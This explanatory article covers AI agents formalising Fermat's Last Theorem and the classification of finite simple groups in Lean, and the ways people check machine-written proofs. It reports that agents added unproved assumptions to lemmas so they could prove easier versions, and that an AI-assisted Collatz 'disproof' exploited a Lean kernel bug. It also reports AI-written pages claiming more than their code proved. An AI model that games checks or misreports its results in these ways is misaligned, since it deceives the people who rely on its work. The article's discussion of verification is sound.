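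- **Wiles.** The curve is modular. Counting its solutions modulo each prime gives a sequence of numbers, and some modular form of weight 2 has the same numbers as coefficients.
- **Ribet.** A modular form also has a level, a whole number that is larger for forms with fewer symmetries. Kenneth Ribet showed how to remove from the level every odd prime whose power in the discriminant is a multiple of p. For the Frey curve this leaves level 2. But the form has to be a cusp form, one that vanishes at the edges of its domain, and there are no nonzero cusp forms of weight 2 and level 2.

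The hardest part is proving that the curve is modular. Wiles began with its mod 3 representation, which takes values in the group of 48 invertible 2 × 2 matrices modulo 3. This group is solvable, the property that the odd-order theorem proves for every finite group of odd order. Because the group is solvable, a theorem of Robert Langlands and Jerrold Tunnell shows that the representation comes from a modular form, provided the representation is irreducible.

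Wiles next had to get from information modulo 3 to information modulo 9, 27 and every higher power of 3, a step called modularity lifting. A ring R describes every extension of the mod 3 representation that meets certain conditions, and a ring T describes the extensions that come from modular forms. If R = T, every allowed extension comes from a modular form, including the Frey curve's own. Taylor and Wiles proved that R = T using carefully chosen extra primes. When the mod 3 representation was unsuitable, Wiles found a second curve with the same mod 5 representation and a better mod 3 one, proved that curve modular, and then started the lifting for the original curve from 5.

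Claude proved these deep theorems only in the special cases the argument needs. The repository's documentation warns against citing any of them as a formalisation of the general theorem. Using only special cases does not weaken the final result, because the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions none of these theorems.

### Buzzard's route

Buzzard's project at Imperial College London, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, is formalising a different proof. According to its README, Richard Taylor planned the route "essentially entirely", in discussions with Buzzard, so Taylor had a large part in both proofs. The introduction to the *Fermat's Last Theorem Blueprint* calls the new route a 21st-century proof because it uses refinements that Khare and Wintenberger, Kisin and others made to the Taylor–Wiles method.

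The two routes start with the same argument and then diverge. Imperial College London's *Towards a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a counterexample gives a Frey curve whose representation would have to be irreducible by Mazur's theorem and reducible by Wiles's. According to a comparison of the projects that Anthropic later asked Claude to write, Imperial's route avoids Langlands–Tunnell and Ribet and builds towards a general modularity lifting theorem. A general theorem is harder to formalise but far more useful for proving other results.

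For the project's first five years, Buzzard promised his funder, the research council EPSRC, only that he would reduce Fermat's Last Theorem to results known in the 1980s. The project assumes those results for now. The blueprint for this phase runs to 86 pages but, according to its introduction, did not contain "anywhere near a proof of FLT". It could therefore guide Claude through the opening but not through most of the argument.

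### Failed attempts and a shared graph

Claude's first attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The 11 days do not include these attempts, and Anthropic does not say how long they took. The attempts still contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate (repetitive text that software generates). That 7% is more than 700,000 lines, which is longer than the whole formal proof of the Kepler conjecture.

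Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics with many AI agents. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem the platform is meant to solve. If agents fill in `sorry`s in a shared set of files, they get in each other's way, and changing one lemma can force Lean to recompile everything that depends on it.

Prove2Me instead stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs. An agent posts a statement on a "card", with a description in ordinary language and `sorry` in place of a proof. Nobody can change the statement after that. Another agent can submit a proof, which must prove exactly that statement, or a disproof, which must prove its negation.

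An agent can also submit a proof-sketch, which derives the theorem from other cards that may still be open. Chen and colleagues give the example of Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture, a result in theoretical computer science. The sketch derives the main theorem from four lemmas. Different agents can work on the lemmas at the same time, because each needs only the statements of the others. Once all the lemmas have proofs, the theorem counts as proved. Agents can see what is still open from the graph of statements leading up to the final theorem. They can also search the descriptions for results to reuse.

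On the public platform, a person has to confirm a project's goal, the definitions it depends on and its main milestones. Agents may add any other lemmas, since a bad lemma cannot make Lean accept an invalid proof of the goal. Fermat's Last Theorem suits this approach well because its statement needs only whole numbers and powers, so people had just one line to get right.

Prove2Me probably mattered a great deal, because a shared graph addresses exactly the failures that Anthropic reports, but nobody has published a run that tests the platform by itself. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab behind Prove2Me, says the platform "made it possible" for Claude to produce the proof. The Next Web, a technology news site, went further in *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* and called the platform the only thing that changed between failure and success. That claim is too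 strong, because Anthropic describes the harness for the August run as new, does not say which model made the earlier attempts, and reused some of their code.

### Eleven days in August

The run started in the early hours of 7 August. Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel, using an internal model that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The main milestones were these, in US Eastern time:

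- 7 August: the agents prove that the extra primes for the Taylor–Wiles argument exist.
- 8 August: they finish the switch between 3 and 5, with about 2,100 theorems proved so far.
- 11 August: they prove that the Frey curve's representation is irreducible.
- 12 August: the total passes 10,000 theorems.
- 14 August: they prove the central step of Ribet's argument.
- 17 August, 11:05 am: they finish the case of Langlands–Tunnell that they need.
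- 17 August, 10:00 pm: they prove the last open statement. Modularity lifting, Ribet's theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem all close within a minute.

The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of 11 August, they estimated in their shared plan that the rest of Mazur's theorem would take one to three weeks, and they finished it that evening. They had also expected one step in the Langlands–Tunnell part to take weeks, but it took two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because an agent's earlier proof already contained the difficult argument. Claude Code had made the same kind of mistake in Vasily Ilin's plasma project.

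Before starting on a statement, an agent usually had other agents check that it was true as written. These checks caught several false statements, but the reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one agent approved a lemma after reasoning about a case without computing it. Another agent then computed that case and disproved the lemma.

That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent found an error in another of its own reviews. It had assumed that if two maps f and g agree after multiplication by a number r, then f = g. This can fail, just as doubling 1 and doubling 7 both give 2 on a 12-hour clock. Here f and g could differ by a point that becomes zero when multiplied by r. Another agent had objected to the lemma, and the reviewer agreed and decided to post a correction.

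Lean would have rejected any attempt to prove these false lemmas, but checking the cards one at a time could miss circular reasoning. If card A relied on card B and B relied on A, both could pass without either being proved. Twenty-five minutes after the theorem closed, a Claude agent told the team that, until an independent recheck, they could accurately say "proved on prove2me" but not yet "FLT is formalized".

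The next morning the team recompiled every card outside the platform, and a day later it built the entire proof as a single Lean project. Two outside tools, a comparator and a second implementation of Lean's kernel, also accepted the proof.

The final proof uses 29,511 of the roughly 30,300 theorems that the agents proved on the platform, along with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside the proof files. It has about 13 million lines, or 10.5 million without boilerplate. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, but the size difference is a poor guide to how much mathematics each contains. Claude later estimated that about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of code elsewhere in the project. The run produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments), or almost 600 for each line of code without boilerplate, so most of the output was presumably reasoning, messages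 and failed attempts.

### What people supplied

Anthropic writes that during the run people "wrote no mathematics and no Lean" beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. They occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. Anthropic quotes two instructions from Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also leads the Columbia group that built Prove2Me. He told the agents that "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", referring to a geometric object that several parts of the proof use, and that they should push to finish Mazur's theorem soon. Anthropic gives these instructions only as examples, although The Next Web reported that "Human input was two sentences".

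Instructions like these help because choosing what to work on next is part of running a large formalisation. But they contain no proof ideas, and Peng may have taken the priorities from the agents' own graph. He works at Columbia's business school, so he was probably not directing the run as a specialist in number theory.

At least one person was following the mathematics closely. In one excerpt, an agent responds to a human reviewer who noticed that the proof used an argument from Mazur's 1977 paper rather than the better-known one from 1978. The agents had finished that step five hours earlier, so the remark did not help them find the argument.

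People had contributed far more before 7 August. The opening reduction follows the Imperial blueprint, and Claude adapted 106 files, with credit, from the Imperial project and from flt-regular, an earlier human formalisation of part of Fermat's Last Theorem. Those files are fewer than 0.2% of the repository's 60,474, but the percentage understates their importance. According to Claude's comparison of the projects, some of the adapted Imperial code deals with the core of modularity lifting, namely the rings of extensions and the method for combining the Taylor–Wiles primes.

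People had also built Mathlib, designed Prove2Me and written the literature that the agents followed. The 1995 exposition already divided the argument into theorems and lemmas, although it left the agents an enormous number of gaps to fill. Choosing that exposition over the modern route was sensible for finishing quickly, but Anthropic does not say whether a person or Claude made the choice.

### The small exponents

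The flt-regular project formalised Ernst Kummer's nineteenth-century proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for exponents that are regular primes. For a prime p, adding the pth roots of 1 to the whole numbers gives a larger number system, in which factorisation into primes may no longer be unique. The class number measures how badly uniqueness fails, and p is regular if it does not divide the class number. The only irregular primes below 100 are 37, 59 and 67, according to *Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes* (2023), an early report on the project. The finished version came out in 2025 as *A complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes in Lean*. Chris Birkbeck, who later helped lead the sphere packing project, is one of its six authors.

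Claude's version of Mazur's argument fails for some primes. It reaches a contradiction by showing that a certain nonzero element would have to be zero. The order of this element is the numerator of (p − 1)/12 in lowest terms, so the argument needs that numerator to be greater than 1. For p = 17 the fraction is 4/3, so the element has order 4 and is not zero. For p = 5, 7 and 13 the fractions are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, so the element is zero and there is no contradiction.

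Anthropic writes that the argument covers 11 and every prime from 17 upwards, and that the other primes need separate treatment. Buzzard, who examined the code, says the argument starts at 17 and relies on the regular-prime formalisation for everything below it. The two accounts disagree only about 11, which the regular-prime formalisation covers anyway, because every prime below 17 is regular.

If Buzzard is right, the published proof depends on human work for the exponents 5, 7, 11 and 13. The proof must cover those cases, because the checks confirmed the theorem for every exponent above 2 using only Lean's standard axioms. The adapted flt-regular code is the obvious source. For larger primes the proof does not need Kummer's theorem. Agents that could formalise Wiles's argument could probably have formalised Kummer's too, so the dependence on human work is little evidence of what they could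 do.

### How autonomous it was

"Largely autonomously" fairly describes the 11 days. Unlike Gauss in the eight-dimensional sphere packing project, the agents had to define much of what Mathlib lacked, including modular curves, their Jacobians and the Galois representations of modular forms. This answers Buzzard's earlier doubts about definitions, at least for those that only have to support one proof. Some of the agents' definitions are too narrow for a general library. For example, the code defines a curve's modularity in terms of a particular equation for the curve.

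The phrase is less accurate for the project as a whole. Probably the most important intervention was the switch to a new way of organising the agents after the early attempts failed, and this happened outside the 11 days. Humans also wrote the code for parts of the proof, and the agents started from a mathematical argument that people had already worked out in full.

Anthropic discloses all of this, including the failures, which makes its account more informative than Math, Inc.'s account of sphere packing in 24 dimensions. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic has not released a full record of what people told the agents, like the prompt log Ilin published. Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's word that the human messages were occasional and as general as the two it quotes.

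### Buzzard's verdict

Buzzard learned about the result after the run had ended. He was at a music festival in Wales when he received an email with the subject "End-to-end Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem". He had never heard of the sender and took them for a crank. He read the email properly a week later, and Anthropic then gave him access to a machine large enough to handle the code before announcing the result.

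In his blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated the company. He had compiled the code and run a comparator on it, and he reported that "it checks out". The code took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, even with 96 processor cores.

According to The Next Web, he also looked for signs of cheating, because people had recently found bugs in Lean that a determined agent might exploit to prove something false. He had an agent list every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It found about 100, and he read them and saw that they defined a convenience tactic. He concluded that a hack was extremely unlikely, since the code plainly developed the mathematics the proof needs. The search relied on an agent to find the right lines, but it was a sensible addition to the standard checks.

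He thought the result told mathematicians essentially nothing new about the theorem. He had already been 99.9% sure the proof was correct, and most number theorists were completely sure. As far as he could tell, the formalisation faithfully follows the early literature and "adds nothing".

The evidence about autoformalisation excited him. He expects that if AI agents can formalise thousands of pages of literature in 11 days, mathematicians will start formalising new research as they produce it. He hopes this will make refereeing less painful and expose papers that rely on unpublished results "known to the experts". He is particularly curious about the Langlands programme, the large body of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with modular forms and their generalisations, because he worries that some of its published arguments are incomplete.

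Buzzard was about as pleased as he had predicted a year earlier, but he does not regard his project as finished. Anthropic went further than he had promised EPSRC in one respect, by proving the 1980s results he had planned to assume. He still has to add the basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib, which would not accept Anthropic's code in its present form. He also promised a document that lets people explore the modern proof, which may be the most important part of the grant. He doubts that Anthropic will write one, and it did not formalise that proof.

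### Eleven days against £1 million

Buzzard ended his assessment by noting that he had received £1 million for five years and wondering whether Anthropic had spent more in 11 days. The company has not said what the run cost. The Next Web multiplied six billion output tokens by Claude Fable 5.1's public price of $50 per million and got $300,000. The figure is only illustrative, and The Next Web presented it that way.

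Anthropic pays less than the public price to run its own model, but the $300,000 figure leaves out the cost of everything the agents read, which can be expensive when they keep returning to long files. It also leaves out the failed attempts, the staff, the development of Prove2Me and the computers that ran Lean. A single clean build of the finished proof takes almost six hours on 96 cores.

Even an exact figure would not make this a fair comparison, because Buzzard's grant pays for reviewed additions to Mathlib and an explanation of the modern proof, and Anthropic produced neither. The company's smaller experiment is more useful to a mathematician planning a project. In three days, its researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions and Prove2Me to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

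## The classification of finite simple groups, and how machine-written code is checked

On 26 October 2026, the company Axiom announced that its AI agents had formalised the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification is a list, so to check its statement a reader has to check the definition of everything on it, whereas anyone who reads Lean can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute or two. AI systems had also written the definitions that Mathlib lacked, and in mid-November Kevin Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones.

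### What the theorem states

The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, because doing one after another gives another of the 24, and each can be undone. Finite groups break down into indivisible pieces, called simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The cube's rotation group breaks down into three cyclic groups of order 2 and one of order 3. The 60 rotations of an icosahedron form a simple group, which can't be broken down further.

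According to the classification, every finite simple group is one of these:

- a cyclic group of prime order;
- an alternating group, which consists of the even permutations of five or more objects;
- a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", built over finite number systems;
- one of 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no family.

Émile Mathieu found the first five sporadic groups in the 1860s and 1870s, and nobody found another until 1965. The largest, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

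The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Much of the difficulty lies in showing that the list of finite simple groups is complete. By the odd-order theorem, every finite simple group that isn't cyclic has an even number of elements, so it must contain an involution, an element other than the identity that is its own inverse. Group theorists studied the involution's centraliser, the subgroup of elements that commute with it, because this subgroup is often enough to identify the whole group. But centralisers take many forms, which need different arguments.

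The proof also works by induction, starting from a hypothetical smallest simple group missing from the list. All the simple pieces of the smaller groups inside it are on the list, and the proof uses detailed facts about them. A paper on one case can therefore depend on many others, which makes gaps hard to see. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete, but the "quasithin" case stayed open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 1,221 pages.

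### Twenty-four days in October

Axiom's agents formalised the classification in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean, more than three times as many as in Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They followed the original, "first-generation" proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 715 papers and books as sources and credits 31 people by role, eight of them for mathematics. The four core contributors include Vasily Ilin, who supervised the plasma project, and Bhavik Mehta from the sphere packing team.

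The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026) describes how they worked. Axiom opened a Slack channel for the project on 1 October and drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks. Agents began claiming tasks the next day. That is very fast for such a detailed plan, so either AI helped write it or some preparation began before the 24 days. A system called AxiomProver coordinated the agents, using several language models that the company has not named. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept the system running.

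Early on, agents kept adding unproved assumptions to lemmas and proving the easier versions, which Ilin had also tried to stop in his own project. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on those assumptions. On 10 October the team celebrated a proof that the Monster is simple. Three days later, dozens of agents wrote code all day and completed only one of the planned stages. The remaining tasks were so large that the agents could not tell how close they were to finishing. The team split the tasks further and made the agents explain how the small proofs would combine into the required result.

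Axiom also built on other people's code. About 1.2 million lines came from the Qiuzhen-CFSG project, which is probably the work of a team mostly at Tsinghua University, three of whose members belong to its Qiuzhen College. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that this team used AI to write 994,000 lines between January and August. They formalised four early theorems of the classification, starting with the odd-order theorem. At the beginning of September, less than eight weeks before Axiom announced the full classification, one member of the team still thought it was a very long way off.

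### Mistakes in the papers

Formalising the classification exposed errors in the published papers, whereas Buzzard had learned essentially nothing new about Fermat's Last Theorem from its formal proof. Most of the errors were misprints or missing hypotheses, but Axiom counts 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. For example, Aschbacher and Smith state in one lemma that two quantities are equal, but the agents found a group for which they are not. Changing the equation to an inequality corrected the lemma, but a later argument relied on the equation, so the team had to extend part of the proof to cover more cases.

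The most serious problem was in John Walter's 1986 work on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which uses information about one part of a group to identify the whole. Walter assumed that applying a certain operation to a group in one family always gives another group in that family. The agents found an exception in PSL₂(49), a group of 2 × 2 matrices with entries from a number system of 49 elements. That system has a symmetry of order 2 that fixes 7 elements. The part of the group that the symmetry fixes leads to PSL₂(7), which is outside Walter's family.

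The theorem still held but needed a different proof. Axiom consulted the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and the key idea came from a theory Solomon had published in 1976. According to 机器之心, the agents then devised and formalised a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", to complete the argument. Axiom's mathematicians later found a shorter argument that does not use this theorem. People therefore deserve a good part of the credit for the repair, although the agents found the error and proved the new theorem.

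### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November, Buzzard published a post on Xena with four questions to ask about any Lean repository, particularly one that an AI system has written. The post uses the classification as one of its examples.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

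### Question 1: is it the right statement?

The formal statement of the classification is in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. The Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean, is incubating the library with the Mathlib Initiative. People write and review roadmaps that set out what to formalise. AI systems write the code and review it. People instruct the AI reviewers to look for misstated definitions and vacuously true theorems. By mid-October the library had more than 3 million lines, making it longer than Mathlib.

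The file with the statement imports over 250,000 of these lines, in more than 900 files. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines that contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups.

He argues that the proof in Axiom's code is by far the strongest evidence for the statement. The same reasoning applies to the Leech lattice in the sphere packing proof. If the definition of the Monster described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, so the statement would be false and nobody could prove it.

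This argument is very strong for the sporadic groups. 机器之心 describes the theorem as matching every finite simple group with a group constructed in the code. If the list has 26 sporadic entries, each a single group, those entries must cover the 26 sporadic groups, which appear nowhere else in the list. Each entry must therefore be a different sporadic group. As long as the infinite families are right, the worst possible mistake is to attach the wrong names to these entries.

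The argument is weaker for the infinite families because it cannot rule out a definition that is too broad. If the definition of one of the sixteen Lie-type families accidentally included extra groups, the theorem would still be true, and easier to prove. If the list included every finite group, the theorem would be worthless. Proving that every group on the list is simple would rule out many such mistakes, but not a "family" defined as all finite simple groups, so somebody still has to read the definitions. A reader with limited time should probably start with the Lie-type families and leave the Monster until later.

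Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a proof can pass every check even when its formal statement badly misrepresents the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis deliberately misstated it using subtraction on Lean's natural numbers, where 6 − 20 is 0. In effect, the code asked for two primes whose sum minus the target is 0, so 3 + 3 works for every even target from 6 upwards. The proof passed six kernel checks, but an independent calculation found that 3 + 3 gave the wrong sum for 999,997 of 999,998 targets.

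His misstatement made a hard problem trivial. Axiom's agents needed 43 million lines and had to repair a published proof along the way, which suggests that the statement they proved was not trivial. This evidence is only circumstantial, because Axiom had given them a plan based on the original proof, and they might have followed it even if a much shorter proof existed.

The definitions can also be tested directly. Tau Ceti's developers call AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and expect trust to grow as people and machines prove more theorems about them. In *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, Höhn (2026) separately built 15 of the sporadic groups and proved their orders and simplicity. Someone could now prove in Lean that his versions are the same groups as Tau Ceti's. Eleven sporadic groups, including the Monster, would still lack this check.

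Errors of this kind also turn up in ordinary work. In November, Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reported an audit of the 26 Lean files behind a website written by instances of a language model. In seven passes, AI agents compared every sentence on the site about what a file proves with the Lean statement and its definitions. Most sentences matched, but thirteen claimed more than the code proved, and the agents reported twenty further discrepancies that nobody had yet corrected. In most of those twenty, the code proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real thing the definition was meant to represent. All 26 files had passed checks by six kernels. The audit is small, and the AI agents may have missed errors or invented some, although all thirteen overstated claims were rechecked before they were corrected.

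### Question 2: does it compile?

Somebody has to download the code and run it through Lean. Code can do harm while it compiles, so Buzzard compiled Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the computer. He had to use a machine with 500 gigabytes of memory. Axiom's code is far longer, so few readers will be able to compile it themselves.

Compiling shows that Lean accepts the files, but Lean also accepts files that contain `sorry`. Whether a file compiles can also depend on the version of Lean. Two of the 26 files in Artificial Wasteland's audit had stopped compiling under newer releases, although nothing was wrong with their mathematics. A repository should therefore specify the release it needs.

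### Question 3: does it prove that statement?

The simplest test is to have Lean list the axioms a theorem uses. The list shows any leftover `sorry` and any claim an agent has declared true without proof. The three standard axioms are propositional extensionality, which makes equivalent propositions equal; a rule about quotients, which lets people treat related objects as equal; and the axiom of choice.

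The list does not expose unproved hypotheses, so Axiom's early lemmas could have passed this test while assuming the difficult part.

The list is enough to catch honest mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes these from code written to mislead its user, and puts unreviewed AI proofs in the second group. It recommends checking such code with Comparator, which the Lean FRO launched in June 2026.

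Comparator takes a challenge file and a solution file. The challenge file contains the theorem's statement, usually with `sorry` as its proof, and comes from someone the user trusts. The solution file contains the same theorem with a real proof, and can come from anyone. The user also names the permitted axioms. Comparator processes the code in a sandbox, checks that the statements match and that the proof uses only those axioms, and then has Lean's kernel check the proof again. If an agent has added a hypothesis to the final theorem, the statements differ and Comparator rejects the solution. Assumptions in earlier lemmas are harmless if the final theorem passes, since someone must have proved them along the way.

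According to the tool's page on Reservoir, the guarantee holds only if the user has not already tried to compile the solution file, presumably because the file could have tampered with the machine. The user must also be able to trust everything the challenge file imports. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that is Mathlib at most, but for the classification it includes Tau Ceti's definitions. A pass on the classification therefore shows that Axiom proved Tau Ceti's statement, but it doesn't answer Question 1.

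### Question 4: does it exploit a bug?

All of this, including Buzzard's argument about the sporadic groups, relies on the kernel rejecting false proofs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted one. Ramana Kumar had published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. It contained no `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which anything follows, and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel was missing a check and that the logical theory behind Lean was not at fault.

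An independent checker is the usual protection against such bugs, because two separately written kernels are unlikely to share one. But the false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main outside kernel, because of a different bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before Gopinathan's report, so anyone relying on two kernels needs current versions of both. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

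Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more programming mistakes. The developers fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presented a bogus proof of the theorem that had received Lean's usual check marks. The bug that allowed this was outside the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

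The longer-term repair came in October, when *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced a single command that rechecks a project in a sandbox with the official kernel, and a stricter setting that adds four other kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind the proof is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO. The official kernel checked the proof, so the check is partly circular, and a bug in Lean's compiler could still affect con-leche. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would probably have to exist in both languages to affect both versions.

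Agreement among current versions of these kernels is strong evidence that a proof is valid. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, but de Moura warns that the current way of using outside kernels does not scale to the largest projects. His examples range from Anthropic's 13 million lines to a repository of more than 50 million, a range that includes Axiom's 43.1 million. He wants a more compact format for exporting proofs, and checkers that recheck only what has changed.

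## OpenAI's mathematics papers and the Lean code attached to them

On 8 September 2026, four days after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI published a theorem about fluids that its AI system had just discovered, with Lean code attached. No referee had read the 166-page proof. People did not need Claude's code to believe Fermat's Last Theorem, but for most people OpenAI's code was the main reason to believe the new result, so what that code checks matters a good deal.

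### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. For an incompressible fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f and ∇ · u = 0

where f is an outside force pushing on the fluid. A solution "blows up" if it starts out smooth and its speed then grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity works against this by smoothing out differences in velocity.

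In blow-up with forcing, the mathematician may choose the force f. Without a further condition on f, the problem would be trivial, because anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, put it into the left-hand side of the first equation and call the result f. However, a force obtained this way will normally blow up too. In OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, the force is smooth and vanishes outside a bounded region of space and time. The fluid starts at rest, its speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1, and its kinetic energy stays bounded.

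The flow is a spinning column that gets thinner and faster. With time τ left, its radius is about τ^(1/2), its height about τ^(1/2 − h) and its speed about τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a fixed number below 1/100. Its energy, the volume times the square of the speed, is about τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero even as the speed grows. The hard part is the edge of the column, where it joins calmer fluid and part of the required force would still become infinite. The proof adds rapidly oscillating pulses there, and the momentum they carry cancels that part of the force.

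The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000 for settling whether such breakdowns happen. Its official description of the problem accepts a proof of any of four statements. Under (A) and (B), smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts, in unbounded space and in a periodic box respectively. Under (C) and (D), in the same two settings, there is some smooth starting state and smooth force for which no smooth solution exists for all time. OpenAI's system proved (C) and (D), which solves the prize problem as officially worded.

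But *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people mean the unforced versions when they talk about the Navier–Stokes problem. The new theorem leaves those open. (A) and (C) could both be true, because (A) covers only fluids that no external force acts on. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

People directed the search, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). They gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, people moved other agents onto Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. A less capable model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to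 write and check the Lean code.

The agents also built on the forcing approach, which Scientific American credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with originally developing. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about work by Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations and denies seeing any of their work before they released it.

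### Three meanings of "checked in Lean"

Someone who hears that Lean has checked the Navier–Stokes result could take this to mean any of the following:

- Lean has accepted a proof of the formal theorem.
- The formal theorem is the one OpenAI announced.
- The Lean proof follows the written proof, so Lean has checked the written argument too.

According to the README in OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the formal theorem is that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. A second theorem covers the periodic case. These are alternatives (C) and (D) of the prize problem, and OpenAI provides instructions for checking them with Comparator. The README mentions only the consequence that matters for the prize, while the main theorem in the paper is more specific and describes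 a flow that starts from rest and blows up at a known time.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. They dispute only that it checks the written argument, and they do not claim that the argument is wrong.

They first use a school-level example to show how a written proof and its Lean code can differ. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The false proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct roots, and Lean accepted it, although the written proof was still wrong. If the only test is whether the code compiles, an AI system can pass by repairing the written proof or by finding another one.

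### Four derivatives or five

Their first example from OpenAI's paper is Lemma 8.6. It concerns functions of two variables, y₁ and y₂, that repeat with period 1 in each. Given such a function F with average zero, the lemma finds a function φ satisfying

(√2 − 1) · ∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F

and bounds the derivatives of φ using those of F.

The proof expresses both functions as Fourier series, which are sums of waves labelled by pairs of integers k = (k₁, k₂). Apart from a constant factor, each coefficient of φ is the matching coefficient of F divided by (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This divisor can be very small. For k = (12, −5) it is about −0.03, so the division makes that coefficient about 34 times larger. The enlargement is at most a constant multiple of 1 + |k|, where |k| is the length of k.

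Taking m derivatives of φ multiplies each coefficient by at most a constant times |k|ᵐ, and dividing by the small divisor can add one more factor of |k|. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4), which leaves terms of size 1/|k|³. The number of pairs k with length near n is proportional to n, so the total is comparable to the sum of n · 1/n³ = 1/n², which is finite. Controlling m derivatives of φ therefore takes m + 4 derivatives of F, as the paper states.

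The Lean proof instead uses terms of size 1/|k|⁴, which requires m + 5 derivatives of F. Its estimate is weaker because it assumes more to reach the same conclusion. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, Lean has therefore not checked the estimate in the paper.

This mismatch looks harmless for the main theorem. The calculation for m + 4 is standard, and F in this lemma has derivatives of every order, so the fifth one exists. The mismatch would matter more to a mathematician citing Lemma 8.6 in another paper, because only the weaker version has a formal proof.

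In the second example, the Lean proof uses a different method from the paper. To rule out every smooth solution, the proof has to show that any two solutions with the same force and the same starting state have the same velocity. Otherwise a different solution might stay smooth after the constructed one blows up. One step bounds the effect of the pressure far from the origin. In the paper, OpenAI relies on a published theorem about Riesz transforms, the operators that give the pressure in terms of the velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier special case of that theorem, combined with an inequality involving the derivatives of the velocity. The two arguments give different bounds, and neither bound obviously implies the other. GPT-6 Astra presumably used the special case because it was easier to formalise.

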